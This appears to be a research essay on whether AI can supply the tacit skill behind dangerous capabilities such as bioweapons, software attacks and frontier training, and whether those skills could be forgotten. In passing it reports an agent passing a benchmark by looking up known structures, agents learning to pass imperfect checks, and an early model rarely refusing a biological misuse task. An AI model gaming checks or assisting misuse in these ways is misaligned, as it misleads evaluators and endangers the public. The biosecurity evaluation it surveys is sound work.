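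These cases are evidence that documents were not enough, as with nuclear weapons. They are weaker evidence about AI, because none of the people involved could ask an AI model what they had done wrong. Some of the failures also had little to do with laboratory skill. Ouagrham-Gormley puts much of the blame on poor organisation, which advice from a model might not fix.

Working scientists interviewed for *Beyond the Desk* (2026) still saw a gap between what AI can do and what laboratory work requires. They described judging problems by sight, touch and even smell. One participant's workplace had considered automating the placement of fragile tissue samples under a microscope, but decided that a person would be quicker and more reliable. Another said that AI could help plan parts of an experiment but not the whole, because that requires knowing how the stations in one's own laboratory fit together.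 These are opinions about current tools, not results from a test comparing the scientists with AI.

### RAND's challenge

Roger Brent and Greg McKelvey of RAND want safety assessors to stop presuming that making a biological weapon requires tacit knowledge, according to *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026), a summary of their 2025 paper. They divide tacit knowledge into separate abilities and argue that a model might put the guidance for each into words. They also questioned models and concluded that the frontier systems of late 2024 could already give meaningful help.

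Brent and McKelvey's main historical example is the Norwegian terrorist Anders Breivik, who had no scientific training but learned from online sources how to build a bomb. They say this was more complex than the laboratory work involved in handling animal viruses. The case shows that one determined person succeeded without a teacher, but not how many others tried and failed. Breivik also did it without AI, so his case is stronger evidence that the tacit-knowledge barrier is weak than it is of what models add.

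In *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) argue against treating laboratory skill as one thing, and estimate how long each kind takes to learn. They work with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation that tests AI models.

| Skill | Estimated time to learn |
|---|---|
| Manual techniques | Days with supervision, weeks without |
| Following a procedure in order and on time | Weeks to months |
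| Recognising common failures | Weeks to months |
| Adapting a procedure to local conditions | Months to years |
| Diagnosing failures that nobody has documented | Years |

They accept that expert judgement is a real barrier, but argue that the simplest kinds of misuse need only the basic skills. They argue that many people can learn these skills, citing the 131,500 degrees in biological and biomedical sciences that American institutions awarded in 2022. But most of those students had teachers and well-equipped laboratories, so the figure is little evidence of how quickly someone could learn alone.

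### What models know about laboratory work

Models do well on written tests of practical knowledge. OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, did better than 94 per cent of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in the experts' own specialities, according to METR (2026). *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) reports that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet, with a 95 per cent range of 2.63 to 6.87. The tasks took up to 13 hours, and the novices with AI beat experts on three of the four tests that experts also took. The models often did better alone than when novices used them.

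This is good evidence that models can put much of what experts know into words. However, all the tasks were done on a computer, and a written question already identifies the problem to solve. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* notes that everyday laboratory work is full of failed experiments and ambiguous images, which tests built from published figures may miss.

Models do less well when they have to decide what to do next. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) took 20 decisions from the records of real laboratories, gave AI agents the evidence available at the time and asked for the next step. The best two, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, each met about 41 per cent of the grading criteria. The agents interpreted earlier experiments well but rarely chose the right next one. One-sentence hints showed that they often had the knowledge they needed but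 had failed to use it. The grading rewards agreement with the laboratory's actual decision, so it may have marked down some reasonable alternatives.

### A trial with 153 novices

The best test of AI coaching is a randomised trial that the research organisation Active Site ran in the summer of 2025, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026). The trial had 153 participants with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. Of these, 76 could use only the internet, while the other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the filters against biological misuse switched off. For eight weeks, both groups worked without teachers on tasks that together modelled the making of a virus, using a harmless one.

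| Outcome | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Experts' and forecasters' prediction for all three core tasks | 27% | 12% |
| Finished all three core tasks | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) |
| Grew cells successfully | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Grew cells successfully, among people who met the attendance rule | 79.7% | 62.5% |

AI made no significant difference to the main result. Among people who met the attendance rule, those with AI did significantly better at growing cells, and across the whole group those with AI succeeded about six days sooner. They were also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. Pooling the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely (95 per cent range 0.74 to 2.62). That range is compatible with slight harm, no effect or a substantial benefit, but probably not with a large jump in what novices could do.

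So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed an effect. If AI had doubled the odds of completing the core tasks, the trial would have had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting it. An earlier pilot by Romero-Severson and colleagues (2025) with ten novices at Los Alamos also found no significant difference.

More than half of the group without AI learned to grow cells without a teacher, even though experts had expected this to be difficult because people usually learn it from a mentor. But hardly anyone in either group finished all three core tasks, so learning one skill quickly does not mean being able to learn the whole set.

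Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Watching someone do a task may teach some skills better than reading an explanation. Four in ten people in the AI group never uploaded an image for a model to examine. People who used the models more did not do better at growing cells.

The trial was easier than reality in some ways, because Active Site supplied the laboratory and materials, and participants did not have to join the tasks into one project. But they could not study at home or ask anyone for help, which made other things harder. Half of them came from biology-related fields, so a random member of the public might do worse.

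### Poor hands or poor advice?

SecureBio and RAND went back to the participants' notebooks and their conversations with the models. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) examines a task that required people to choose the right materials before doing any work by hand. In the original count, 56 people in the AI group requested the right materials but only 12 of them (21 per cent) then succeeded, which made lack of manual skill look like the main obstacle.

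But many had requested wrong materials along with the right ones. According to the notebooks, only 29 people used a combination and a method that could have worked in their last attempt. If the 12 successes came from those 29, the success rate for the hands-on part was as high as 41 per cent. Many of the others had followed bad advice, so some of the failures that had seemed due to a lack of manual skill were due to incorrect information.

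The 29 may have been more careful or more able than the rest, so better advice might help the others less than the 41 per cent suggests. Rodriguez and colleagues also report that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly written questions better, and they expect future trials to find a larger effect. Better advice should help novices with steps they can do on a computer, but only another laboratory trial can show how much it helps them finish the work.

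Models improve faster than trials like this can test them. An organiser of the Active Site trial wrote for METR that it cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, and that developers released four frontier models while it was running. By December 2026 the best open-weight models were well ahead of the models that most participants had used, so withholding weights can no longer keep the level of help those participants had from anyone. The important unknown is how much more help current frontier models provide.

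The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that forecasters thought a human-caused outbreak would be twice as likely if a repeat trial found a fivefold benefit from AI. Hong and colleagues' estimate makes an effect that large unlikely for the models of 2025, but it doesn't cover experts, who are better at spotting wrong answers and might gain more. METR notes that a trial with expert teams would be considerably harder to run.

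### Laboratories that do the work

The user's manual skill matters less if a machine can carry out the experiment. Scientists at Shanghai Jiao Tong University have built AutoDNA, a laboratory in which AI agents turn a written request into an experiment and run the instruments. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents*, points out that people still built the laboratory, prepared and replenished its supplies, dealt with some equipment failures and interpreted some of the results. The demonstrations did not involve living cells.

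AutoDNA therefore moves the need for skill from the person making the request to the people running the laboratory. That could still widen access, since one skilled team can serve many unskilled users. But a laboratory that takes requests can check and refuse them, much as the host of a closed-weight model can.

Robots that can work in an ordinary laboratory are less advanced. *LabVLA* (2026), a study of models that control laboratory robots, describes a large gap between a system that succeeds in simulation and one that a scientist would trust with a real experiment. In real laboratories, equipment drifts, materials vary and failures occur that no test includes.

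*LabApprentice* (2026) tested a robot agent that writes down what it learns during an experiment and reads the notes before the next one. Each run starts with a fresh session, so the agent's experience carries over through the notes. The agent thereby records some practical skill as text and programs that other robots might use. A person still stood at the bench to answer the agent's requests, and the experiments covered only five tasks, so the study is an early example of AI recording skill and does not show that AI can run a laboratory alone.

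### Rebuilding AI tools from a description

AI is further along at building other AI, which is mostly done on a computer. In *ReproBAIT* (Muthupandiyan, Dur and colleagues, 2026), AISI and SecureBio tested whether coding agents could rebuild specialised AI models used in biology. Each agent received the model's original training data and either the full paper describing the model or only its abstract. It had 12 hours to design and train a replacement on one chip, without internet access.

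The scores below are averages over three attempts, as a percentage of the original tool's score on one measure.

| Tool | Claude Opus 5, abstract only | Claude Opus 5, full paper | Kimi K3, full paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed-source designer of molecules | 101.6 | 100.7 | 99.2 |
| Designer of protein sequences | 101.0 | 109.5 | 92.0 |
| Generator of protein structures | 19.6 | 22.8 | 0 |

Nobody had published the code or weights of the first tool, yet Kimi K3, an open-weight model, matched it on this measure. Attempts cost about $13 on average. Publishing only the abstract would have given no protection either, because the agents did as well with the abstract as with the full paper. AISI's *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026) warns that rebuilding tools this way could undermine efforts to prevent misuse by restricting access to them.

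However, an agent can match a tool's score on one measure without matching the tool, and the measure for the closed-source tool was so easy that every agent scored near the maximum. The agents also received the training data, which someone trying to copy a private tool might not have. Where a tool's code was public, the agents may have remembered parts of it. On the hardest tool, GPT-5.6 Sol got a high score by looking up known structures instead of building a generator. The result is strong evidence that agents can replace some of the skill needed to build small models, but it is not evidence that they can build a frontier model.

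### Reproducing published research

The laser builders Collins studied found that published papers left out details they needed. An AI that could fill such gaps would make secrecy about methods less effective. *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (Hughes, inherent, 2026) describes a set of 310 tasks drawn from 100 papers on machine learning and its scientific uses. Each task is to reproduce a figure from a paper without seeing the figure, within a limited time and computing budget.

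Leading agents left plenty of room for improvement. Faraday, a 27-billion-parameter model that inherent trained for this work, did better than Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Faraday directs other coding agents, which write the code, so part of its skill may lie in deciding what to try. An agent can apparently learn some of the experimental judgement that papers omit through repeated practice, although inherent's scores come from its own automatic grader.

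AI systems have fewer gaps to fill when a study's code and data are published. *An LLM Workflow That Reproduces, Improves, and Extends Published Economics Research* (Schwartz, Andrews and Shapiro, 2026) applied an AI workflow to the files behind 4,452 economics articles. The workflow flagged discrepancies in 3,460 of the articles, found a way to speed up a calculation at least tenfold in 496, and developed an extension to 923. The files already specified the original calculations, so these results are stronger evidence that AI systems can work skillfully with explicit knowledge than that they can recover knowledge nobody recorded.

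### AI doing AI research

A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR's doubling time for this horizon, on mostly software tasks, is about 3.6 months. According to METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), the horizon was about an hour in March 2025. By November 2026, the best public models had reached up to 27 hours on a newer, harder set of tasks. They usually matched or beat the skilled people METR had tested on coding and optimisation.

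Most of these tasks have checkable answers, but a frontier developer's work includes much else. Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that AI wrote most of its production code but had not significantly sped up its overall progress, so writing code was evidently not what had limited the company's speed. About 88 per cent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*.

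In an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the company's leaders, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains, The News International reported. He may have meant gains made since October, or help that kept progress from slowing. Unlike the October statement, his remark gave no figures, so it is hard to tell how much had changed in between.

Epoch AI's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026) examined the judgement involved in research by giving six recent models tasks from Epoch AI staff's own work. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee on any task. The models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempt and struggled to identify the most important findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people. Two Claude models did reach a contractor's level at analysing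 a data centre.

This resembles the pattern in LabBench, where agents understood the evidence but chose the wrong next experiment. In both fields, AI has taken over more of the execution than of the judgement about what is worth doing. This still helps an experienced team that wants to replicate a frontier model, because its own people can supply the judgement. A newcomer gains less because it lacks people who would notice when an agent had wasted a month of computing.

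### Recovering source code from a finished game

AI can recover know-how from a finished product, such as a video game. Programmers write a game in source code that people can read, then convert it into machine code that a computer can run. Companies usually sell only the machine code. For years, volunteers worked backwards from it, writing new source code piece by piece. By October 2026, hobbyists with AI agents could do much of this work far faster. The hobbyist site decomp.dev announced on 15 October that it was closing because AI had broken the community side of the work, according to 404 Media's *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down*.

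TechSpot's *Decompilation on Steroids* explains why decompilation suits AI. An agent can write source code, compile it and compare the result with the original. If the two differ, the agent changes its code and tries again. No person has to judge the attempts, and each failure costs little, so the agent can keep trying as long as someone pays for the computing.

Researchers have turned the same kind of work into tests. *MirrorCode* (O'Connell, 2026) reports that AI can rebuild entire programs without their original source code. In Meta's ProgramBench, an agent gets a program it can run but not read, and has to write a new one that behaves the same way. Vetto's *ProgramBench Vetted* says that leading agents spent 23 to 34 per cent of their actions experimenting on the original to find out what it did, because the usage documentation was incomplete.

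The agents recover what the program does, though not necessarily why its designers wrote it that way. Matching the program's behavior is enough to make a working copy, but designing a better game still requires understanding the original designers' choices.

With Fogbank, by contrast, officials had samples and records of the material but needed years to make it again. The difference is partly in how hard it is to check the result. Two files can be compared in seconds, but making and testing a batch of material requires a plant, trained staff and time.

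### Which dangerous capabilities can a computer check?

Small chances of success add up over many attempts. Suppose each attempt has a 1 per cent chance of success, independently of the others. An agent that can check one attempt a minute makes 500 in a little over eight hours, which gives it a 99 per cent chance of success. Someone whose attempts take two weeks each makes 26 in a year and has a 23 per cent chance. The two start with the same skill, but the agent can raise its chance of success by using more computing. In practice an agent also learns from its failures, which widens the gap.

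| Capability | How someone checks an attempt | Time for one check |
|---|---|---|
| Attacking software | Run the attack on a copy of the program | Seconds to minutes |
| Rebuilding a program | Compare its behaviour with the original | Seconds to minutes |
| Training a frontier model | Test small versions, then train the full model | Hours for small versions, months for the full model |
| Laboratory biology | Carry out the experiment and measure the result | Days to weeks |
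| Making a nuclear weapon | Build the parts and test them | Months to years |

AI should therefore reduce the need for human skill more quickly in attacking software than in any other dangerous capability. The results from the simulated company networks fit this. Training a frontier model falls in between, because agents can run thousands of small experiments but can't cheaply check whether a method still works at full size.

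A computer can sometimes replace a slow physical trial by predicting its result, but how much this helps depends on how accurate the prediction is. In ReproBAIT, Claude Opus 5's two best attempts to reproduce the protein structure generator reached about 60 per cent of the original's score. But nearly all of their designs lacked a common structural feature found in 98 of the original tool's 100 designs, and Muthupandiyan and colleagues suspect that this made it easier for them to score well. An agent that practises against an imperfect check learns to pass that check, so someone still has to test in a laboratory whether its designs work.

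### Help that the host withholds

How much a model helps a novice also depends on whether it refuses the request. Hong and colleagues switched off the filters that ordinary customers face, so their trial measured what the models could contribute rather than what the public could get from them. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes OpenAI's latest model as highly capable in biology, with no sudden jump over earlier ones. Every version with full safeguards refused SecureBio's misuse task.

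An early version without the outside filters had rarely refused that task, and OpenAI changed it after SecureBio reported the problem. A developer can make such a change only while it controls the model. METR's proposal to run laboratory trials twice a year also depends on this control, because the developer would tighten its safeguards if a trial found more danger than expected. The developer of an open-weight model could not tighten the safeguards on copies that people had already downloaded.

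Safeguards also withhold help from people with good reasons to ask. *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026) describes a researcher's question to several models about a method for preparing clinical samples. Claude Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds. All the others answered, and an expert gave the best answers from Kimi K3 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro 85 per cent, compared with 75 per cent for Claude Opus 5. One question and one judge are too few to rank the models at biology, but the example shows that a scientist refused by one model can already get a good answer from another. Someone with worse intentions can do the same if an open-weight model knows enough.

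### Skills that people stop learning

Reliance on AI may also make human skill scarcer. MIT's *Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?* (2026) summarises a theoretical model by the economists Daron Acemoglu, Dingwen Kong and Asuman Ozdaglar. In their model, people who solve their own problems add to a shared stock of knowledge, as a programmer does by posting the solution to a rare bug. An AI that gives good personal advice removes much of the reason to do this. Each person benefits at first, but the shared stock shrinks and learning things oneself becomes less valuable. Once the stock falls below a certain level, the decline becomes self-reinforcing.

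In the economists' model, moderately accurate AI can make people better off, but very accurate AI can make them worse off. They suggest pausing the use of AI agents until shared knowledge has recovered, then permanently limiting the accuracy of the agents' advice. That is a drastic policy to base on a theory. The MIT summary cites falling activity on Wikipedia and on Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, as suggestive evidence, but a fall in activity does not show that people know less. The model also predicts a smaller loss if professions require training or if AI adds new knowledge of its own.

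The closure of decomp.dev fits part of the theory. Volunteers there had learned from one another while they rebuilt games. When an agent does the job alone, people learn from it only if they study its work, so fewer people may know how to rebuild games even though the games still get rebuilt.

For dangerous skills, this loss of expertise could work as a barrier. A person who has always relied on a model to find software flaws may be unable to attack anything without one, in which case a host that cuts off access also removes the capability. But anyone can keep a copy of an open-weight model, and defenders would lose their skills too. A security team that had let its expertise lapse would have been poorly prepared in June 2026, when Anthropic's customers lost access to Fable 5 for two weeks.

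## Whether frontier AI capabilities could be forgotten

People who rely on AI may stop learning the skills it replaces. It is less clear whether they could also forget how to make AI. MacKenzie and Spinardi's reasoning about nuclear weapons implies that a capability disappears only if everyone stops practising it, nobody trains successors, and newcomers cannot recreate it from the surviving artefacts and documents.

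Forgetting how to train frontier models is different from losing the models that already exist. With nuclear weapons the two losses are linked, because warheads age and someone has to know how to repair them. A weight file doesn't age in this way. Its owner can copy it to a new disk every few years, and it will work as well as it did on the first day. People could therefore forget how to train a frontier model and go on using the old ones for decades. (Machine unlearning, the removal of particular knowledge from a single model, is a different subject, since it leaves every other model and every engineer as they were.)

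### If everyone stopped training

Nobody has stopped frontier AI training for long, so the closest evidence comes from nuclear testing, which the United States ended in 1992. Ritchie describes how the country tried to stay ready to resume. A 1993 presidential directive required the Department of Energy to be able to carry out a test within 24 to 36 months of an order. The test site held exercises and kept a list of retired staff to call on.

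A 2021 review by the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory nevertheless concluded that the country would struggle to meet the deadline. The test teams had dispersed, first-hand knowledge had faded and most of the equipment was no longer in use. A retired Los Alamos manager wrote that testing would have to be "reinvented, not simply resumed".

A large technical skill can fade within thirty years even when a government pays to keep it, as the skill of nuclear testing did. The skill of frontier training could fade too, since a training run also needs many specialists working together. But the weapons laboratories stayed open, and only the skill of testing faded. A ban on frontier training would similarly leave people running and adapting old models, and training small ones in universities. Sims's objection to uninvention applies here, since knowledge changes to fit whatever work continues.

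Ritchie borrows a distinction between weak and strong decline. In weak decline, people stop making a technology but keep the equipment, staff and institutions behind it; in strong decline, they lose those too. A halt to frontier training would begin as weak decline. To turn it into strong decline, governments would probably have to end much small-scale machine learning too, including the kind used to analyze medical scans.

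### The people who know how

Few people have led a frontier training run. The core teams behind GPT-3 and OPT-175B were small. Teams have grown since, but the know-how is recent and largely unpublished. This makes forgetting more likely, because the know-how depends on fewer people and a newcomer would find fewer records of it.

However, the field's researchers are young, which would slow the forgetting. A researcher who is 30 when training stops will still be able to teach twenty years later, at 50. She will be out of practice, as the nuclear test teams were, but she will remember many of the approaches that failed, which papers often leave out. The second condition would therefore take closer to fifty years than twenty to meet, even if nobody trains a successor.

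### Files and papers

Open-weight models break the third condition outright as far as using AI is concerned, because anyone with the weight file can use the model's trained skills without its makers. Destroying every copy would be very difficult. If each of the 94,403 early downloads of the full GLM-5.3 were a separate copy and governments destroyed 99.99 per cent of them, about nine would remain, and anyone with one of those could make as many more as they wanted. The true number of copies may be lower, because some people download a file repeatedly, or higher, because others pass their copies on.

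The surviving documents on training new models, such as DeepSeek's account of R1 and Meta's logbook, are good but incomplete. A competent team could probably train a respectable model using these and the free training software, though it would have to rediscover whatever the leading developers have kept secret. Surviving open-weight models could help with reading and coding, but less with choosing experiments.

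### The skill of making chips

The strongest argument that frontier AI capabilities could be forgotten is that model weights are useless without chips, which wear out, and making advanced chips takes a great deal of tacit skill.

All of today's most advanced AI chips depend on extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, which uses light to print very fine circuits on silicon (VerWey, *Tracing the Emergence of Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography*, 2024). Only the Dutch company ASML sells the machines. Each has more than 100,000 components, and ASML relies on 5,100 suppliers (Low, Turner and Dean, *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress*, 2026). ASML built its first prototype in 2001, but chipmakers did not use its EUV machines for commercial production until 2019.

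Competitors can buy the same equipment as TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes many of the most advanced chips, but TechSpot's *How did TSMC get good* points out that no manual explains how to work at the leading edge. TSMC's engineers solve problems quickly because they have probably seen them before. When TSMC set out to make chips in the United States, documents alone were a poor way to pass on this knowledge, and people had to watch one another solve problems in the same building. DevelopSense's *Tacit Knowledge Transfer Makes the News* (2023) discusses an article by the journalist John Naughton, who was reminded of Collins's study of the laser builders.

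*Nanomodular Electronics* (2023) reports that even older chips take a massive amount of tacit knowledge to make, and that fewer people have it because companies have merged and the workforce is ageing. Rising costs and economies of scale also limit the number of leading firms, according to *Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains* by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), an American research group.

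China's attempt to build its own EUV machine shows what it takes to recover this skill from outside. Export controls have kept ASML from selling one there. Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (2025) reported that a secret laboratory in Shenzhen had completed a prototype in early 2025, using parts from older ASML machines. Former ASML engineers led the work, and people close to the project said that copying the machines would have been nearly impossible without them. The laboratory also uses a camera at each desk to film about 100 recent graduates taking components apart and reassembling them, in effect trying to record a manual skill.

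By December 2025 the prototype could produce EUV light but had not made a working chip. The government wanted working chips by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. Low and colleagues' starting estimate for large-scale commercial production is the late 2030s. *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W* (Li, 2026) reports that in October 2026 another Chinese company showed an EUV light source that was still three to five years from mass production.

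Even having a complete machine might not shorten this by much. The US government told ASML in June 2026 that it suspected one had reached China, which ASML denied. *ASML's Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography and the Limits of Reverse Engineering in China* (Gilli, Gilli and colleagues, 2026) argues that taking a machine apart could speed up work on components but would not provide ASML's experience of making them work together, its supplier relationships or its ability to maintain the finished machine.

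On the other hand, CSET once saw little chance of a Chinese company making an EUV machine in the foreseeable future (*The Chip-Making Machine at the Center of Chinese Dual-Use Concerns*). The Shenzhen prototype doesn't yet make chips, but that forecast already looks too confident. As with nuclear weapons, a determined state that can hire a few experienced people seems to be slowed down rather than stopped.

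The larger weakness in the case for forgetting is that chip-making would continue even if AI ended. EUV machines also make chips for smartphones, so the companies that build the machines would retain the skill, just as nuclear power stations preserve part of the skill needed to build the bomb. Losing EUV would not end AI either. The Chinese chipmaker SMIC makes fairly advanced chips on older machines, though at higher cost and with more defects. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on a type of chip that Nvidia introduced in 2017, before anyone used EUV commercially.

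### A world that stops on one day

Suppose a ban stops all frontier training on 1 January 2027 and everyone obeys it. In one version, open-weight models that people have already downloaded stay in circulation. In the other, every copy of every trained model disappears, including the closed-weight ones. Chip factories keep running in both.

| | Downloaded weights survive | Every trained model is gone |
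|---|---|---|
| After 5 years | Anyone with the hardware can use the open-weight models of 2026. Former staff could soon resume training. | Nobody has a frontier model. Former staff could train one from memory, papers and code. |
| After 20 years | The old models still work. Training skill has faded, but veterans and the models themselves could help to restore it. | Veterans are out of practice. Newcomers could rebuild early models from the papers, then work towards the frontier. |
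| Condition that fails | Surviving artefacts are enough, from the first day | The people are still alive, and the documents are enough for a start |

If the weights survived, people would still have the models they had downloaded before the halt. Twenty years of software fixes would make those old models less useful for hacking, but their help with biology might be nearly as dangerous as before. Outsiders could use every model except the closed-weight ones that developers had kept secure.

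Destroying every weight file would be a much greater loss, but some of what the models had learned would survive in the vast number of their answers that people have saved in documents, programs and web pages. A rebuilding team could distil those answers into a new model, which OpenAI could not do in 2019.

OpenAI announced GPT-2 about seven years before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. A team that started again in 2047 would know the main methods and have modern chips, so it might well be faster, although the Soviet bomb took slightly longer to build than the American one it copied. Seven years is therefore only a rough guide, but it suggests that forgetting how to train models would set the world back years rather than generations.

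The outcome changes if the factories that make AI chips also close, leaving the world with, for example, a million H200-class chips and no replacements.

| Share of chips that fail each year | Chips left after 5 years | Chips left after 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 590,000 | 122,000 |
| 30% | 168,000 | 800 |

Chip failures would prevent people from training models long before they prevented people from running them. At the lower failure rate, the chips left after 20 years could run about 8,000 copies of a model with two trillion weights, at fifteen chips each. At the higher rate, they could run about 50 copies, but too few chips would remain to repeat the training of DeepSeek's V3, which used 2,048 chips of a similar generation.

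If no one had made an advanced chip for 20 years, restarting production could take decades, judging by the 18 years ASML took to get from a prototype to commercial production. Such a halt would come closest to uninvention, but it would also deprive the world of new phones and computers, and some chip owners could keep running downloaded models until the chips failed.

### What proposals to halt AI require

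People who want to stop dangerous AI development mostly do not count on anyone forgetting how to do it. In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025), Barnett, Scher and Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute compared five plans, two of which they had devised.

| Plan | How it would stop dangerous development |
|---|---|
| Last-minute Wake-up | An emergency response after serious harm, then worldwide monitoring of AI computing and bans on some research |
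| Chip Production Moratorium | No new cutting-edge chips anywhere |
| A Narrow Path | Licences for large training runs, and a treaty against superhuman AI for two decades |
| Keep the Future Human | Limits on computing enforced by the chips themselves, and heavier liability for developers |
| Superintelligence Strategy | States threaten to sabotage one another's dangerous projects, and keep chips, methods and weights from rogue groups |

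Every plan needs control over chips, because ideas are easier to move than data centres. Most plans also need to keep strong models from spreading. Barnett and colleagues warn that once such models have spread, controlling them could become impossible. This is hardest for Last-minute Wake-up, because it starts only after models have become very capable. The plan would exempt ordinary computers from monitoring if possible, but governments might have to monitor them if strong models were already in circulation or needed little computing power.

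Barnett and colleagues also graded how ready the measures against spread were in 2025. Controlled access and limits on open release faced no technical obstacle, while securing weights and methods needed significant work. None of these measures restricts a copy that is already outside the developer's control. Such a copy would still be restricted if the model had been built to run only on particular hardware, or built so that nobody could retrain it for dangerous uses. Neither approach had a working prototype, and neither would help with the open-weight models already in circulation.

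The Chip Production Moratorium comes closest to making capabilities be forgotten, although that is not its purpose. The production it would shut down takes place in only dozens of advanced factories, which rival states could monitor themselves. Barnett and colleagues think it might delay dangerous AI by decades, even without controls on existing chips or research. In 2025 they cited a forecast that the world's AI computing power would grow tenfold within two years, so the delay depends on acting early.

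A moratorium of that length would probably also erode the skill of making advanced chips. Its supporters want governments to be able to lift a halt once AI is safe, which would get harder the longer the chip factories stayed closed. Keeping the factories' staff in practice would preserve that option, but it would also make it easier for a government to cheat.

### Taking apart the demand as well

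In Ritchie's account, nuclear disarmament requires dismantling the institutions behind the weapons and ending the desire to have them, as well as forgetting how to build them. He accepts that no disarmament is totally irreversible, since a state that wants the bomb regardless of time and cost will probably get it. The practical aim is "adequate" irreversibility, which makes rearming slow, expensive and unattractive.

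In a passage Ritchie quotes, MacKenzie imagines a world without car factories, petrol or roads, where no one alive has ever driven and everyone is happy with another form of transport. Libraries might still have books on motor mechanics, but people would in a sense have uninvented the car. Their contentment matters as much as the missing factories, because people who wanted cars would start reading the books.

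The American nuclear weapons complex began to lose its skills in the 1990s, though nobody planned it. With the Soviet Union gone, senior officials lost interest in nuclear weapons, officers saw fewer reasons to make a career in them, and the Rocky Flats plant closed. Officials estimated that moving its work elsewhere would take at least 12 years. The government then spent heavily to reverse the decline because it still wanted the weapons. Loss of interest can therefore erode skills quickly, but the erosion stops when someone with money wants the capability back.

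Disarmament can also require new institutions. After the Soviet collapse, the United States helped to set up science centres in Moscow and Kyiv that gave former weapons scientists civilian work. Barnett and colleagues list a harsher measure for AI, which is to track where key researchers are and whom they work for. Governments might need both. Shenzhen's recruitment of retired ASML engineers suggests that even a few experienced people who are out of work can be very valuable to others.

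Demand for AI is moving the other way. In a joint report in November, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on China warned that American companies could become as dependent on Chinese open-weight models as phone carriers had been on equipment from Huawei and ZTE. Congress had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace that equipment. According to Smalley (2026) in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, the committees warned that removing the models once they were established would take several years and cost taxpayers billions.

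Evidence from the companies themselves suggests that replacing these models would take less time. The food delivery company DoorDash estimated that replacing one model embedded in a larger system would take six months, but said it could switch away from most of its other uses almost immediately, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). Network equipment is a poor guide to how long this takes because replacing it requires physical work on masts, while replacing a model does not. The estimate of years may still prove right if companies build many more systems around these models before anyone tells them to stop using them.

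Finding the models may be harder than replacing them. Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, built its Composer 2 model on a Moonshot AI model, and the public learned this only after an independent developer identified the underlying model. The House Homeland Security Committee notes that users can adapt and rename a downloaded model and pass it on inside other products. If a government could not find every copy held by companies that cooperated with its inquiry, it would have little chance of finding copies that people had hidden.

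Those companies would also be replacing one model with another. The two committee chairmen want American developers to offer open-weight models that match the Chinese ones, so even the politicians most worried about this dependence want more open-weight models available. Airbnb uses Chinese models in about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. If it had to give them up, it would look for a replacement, which would give developers a reason to keep training models.
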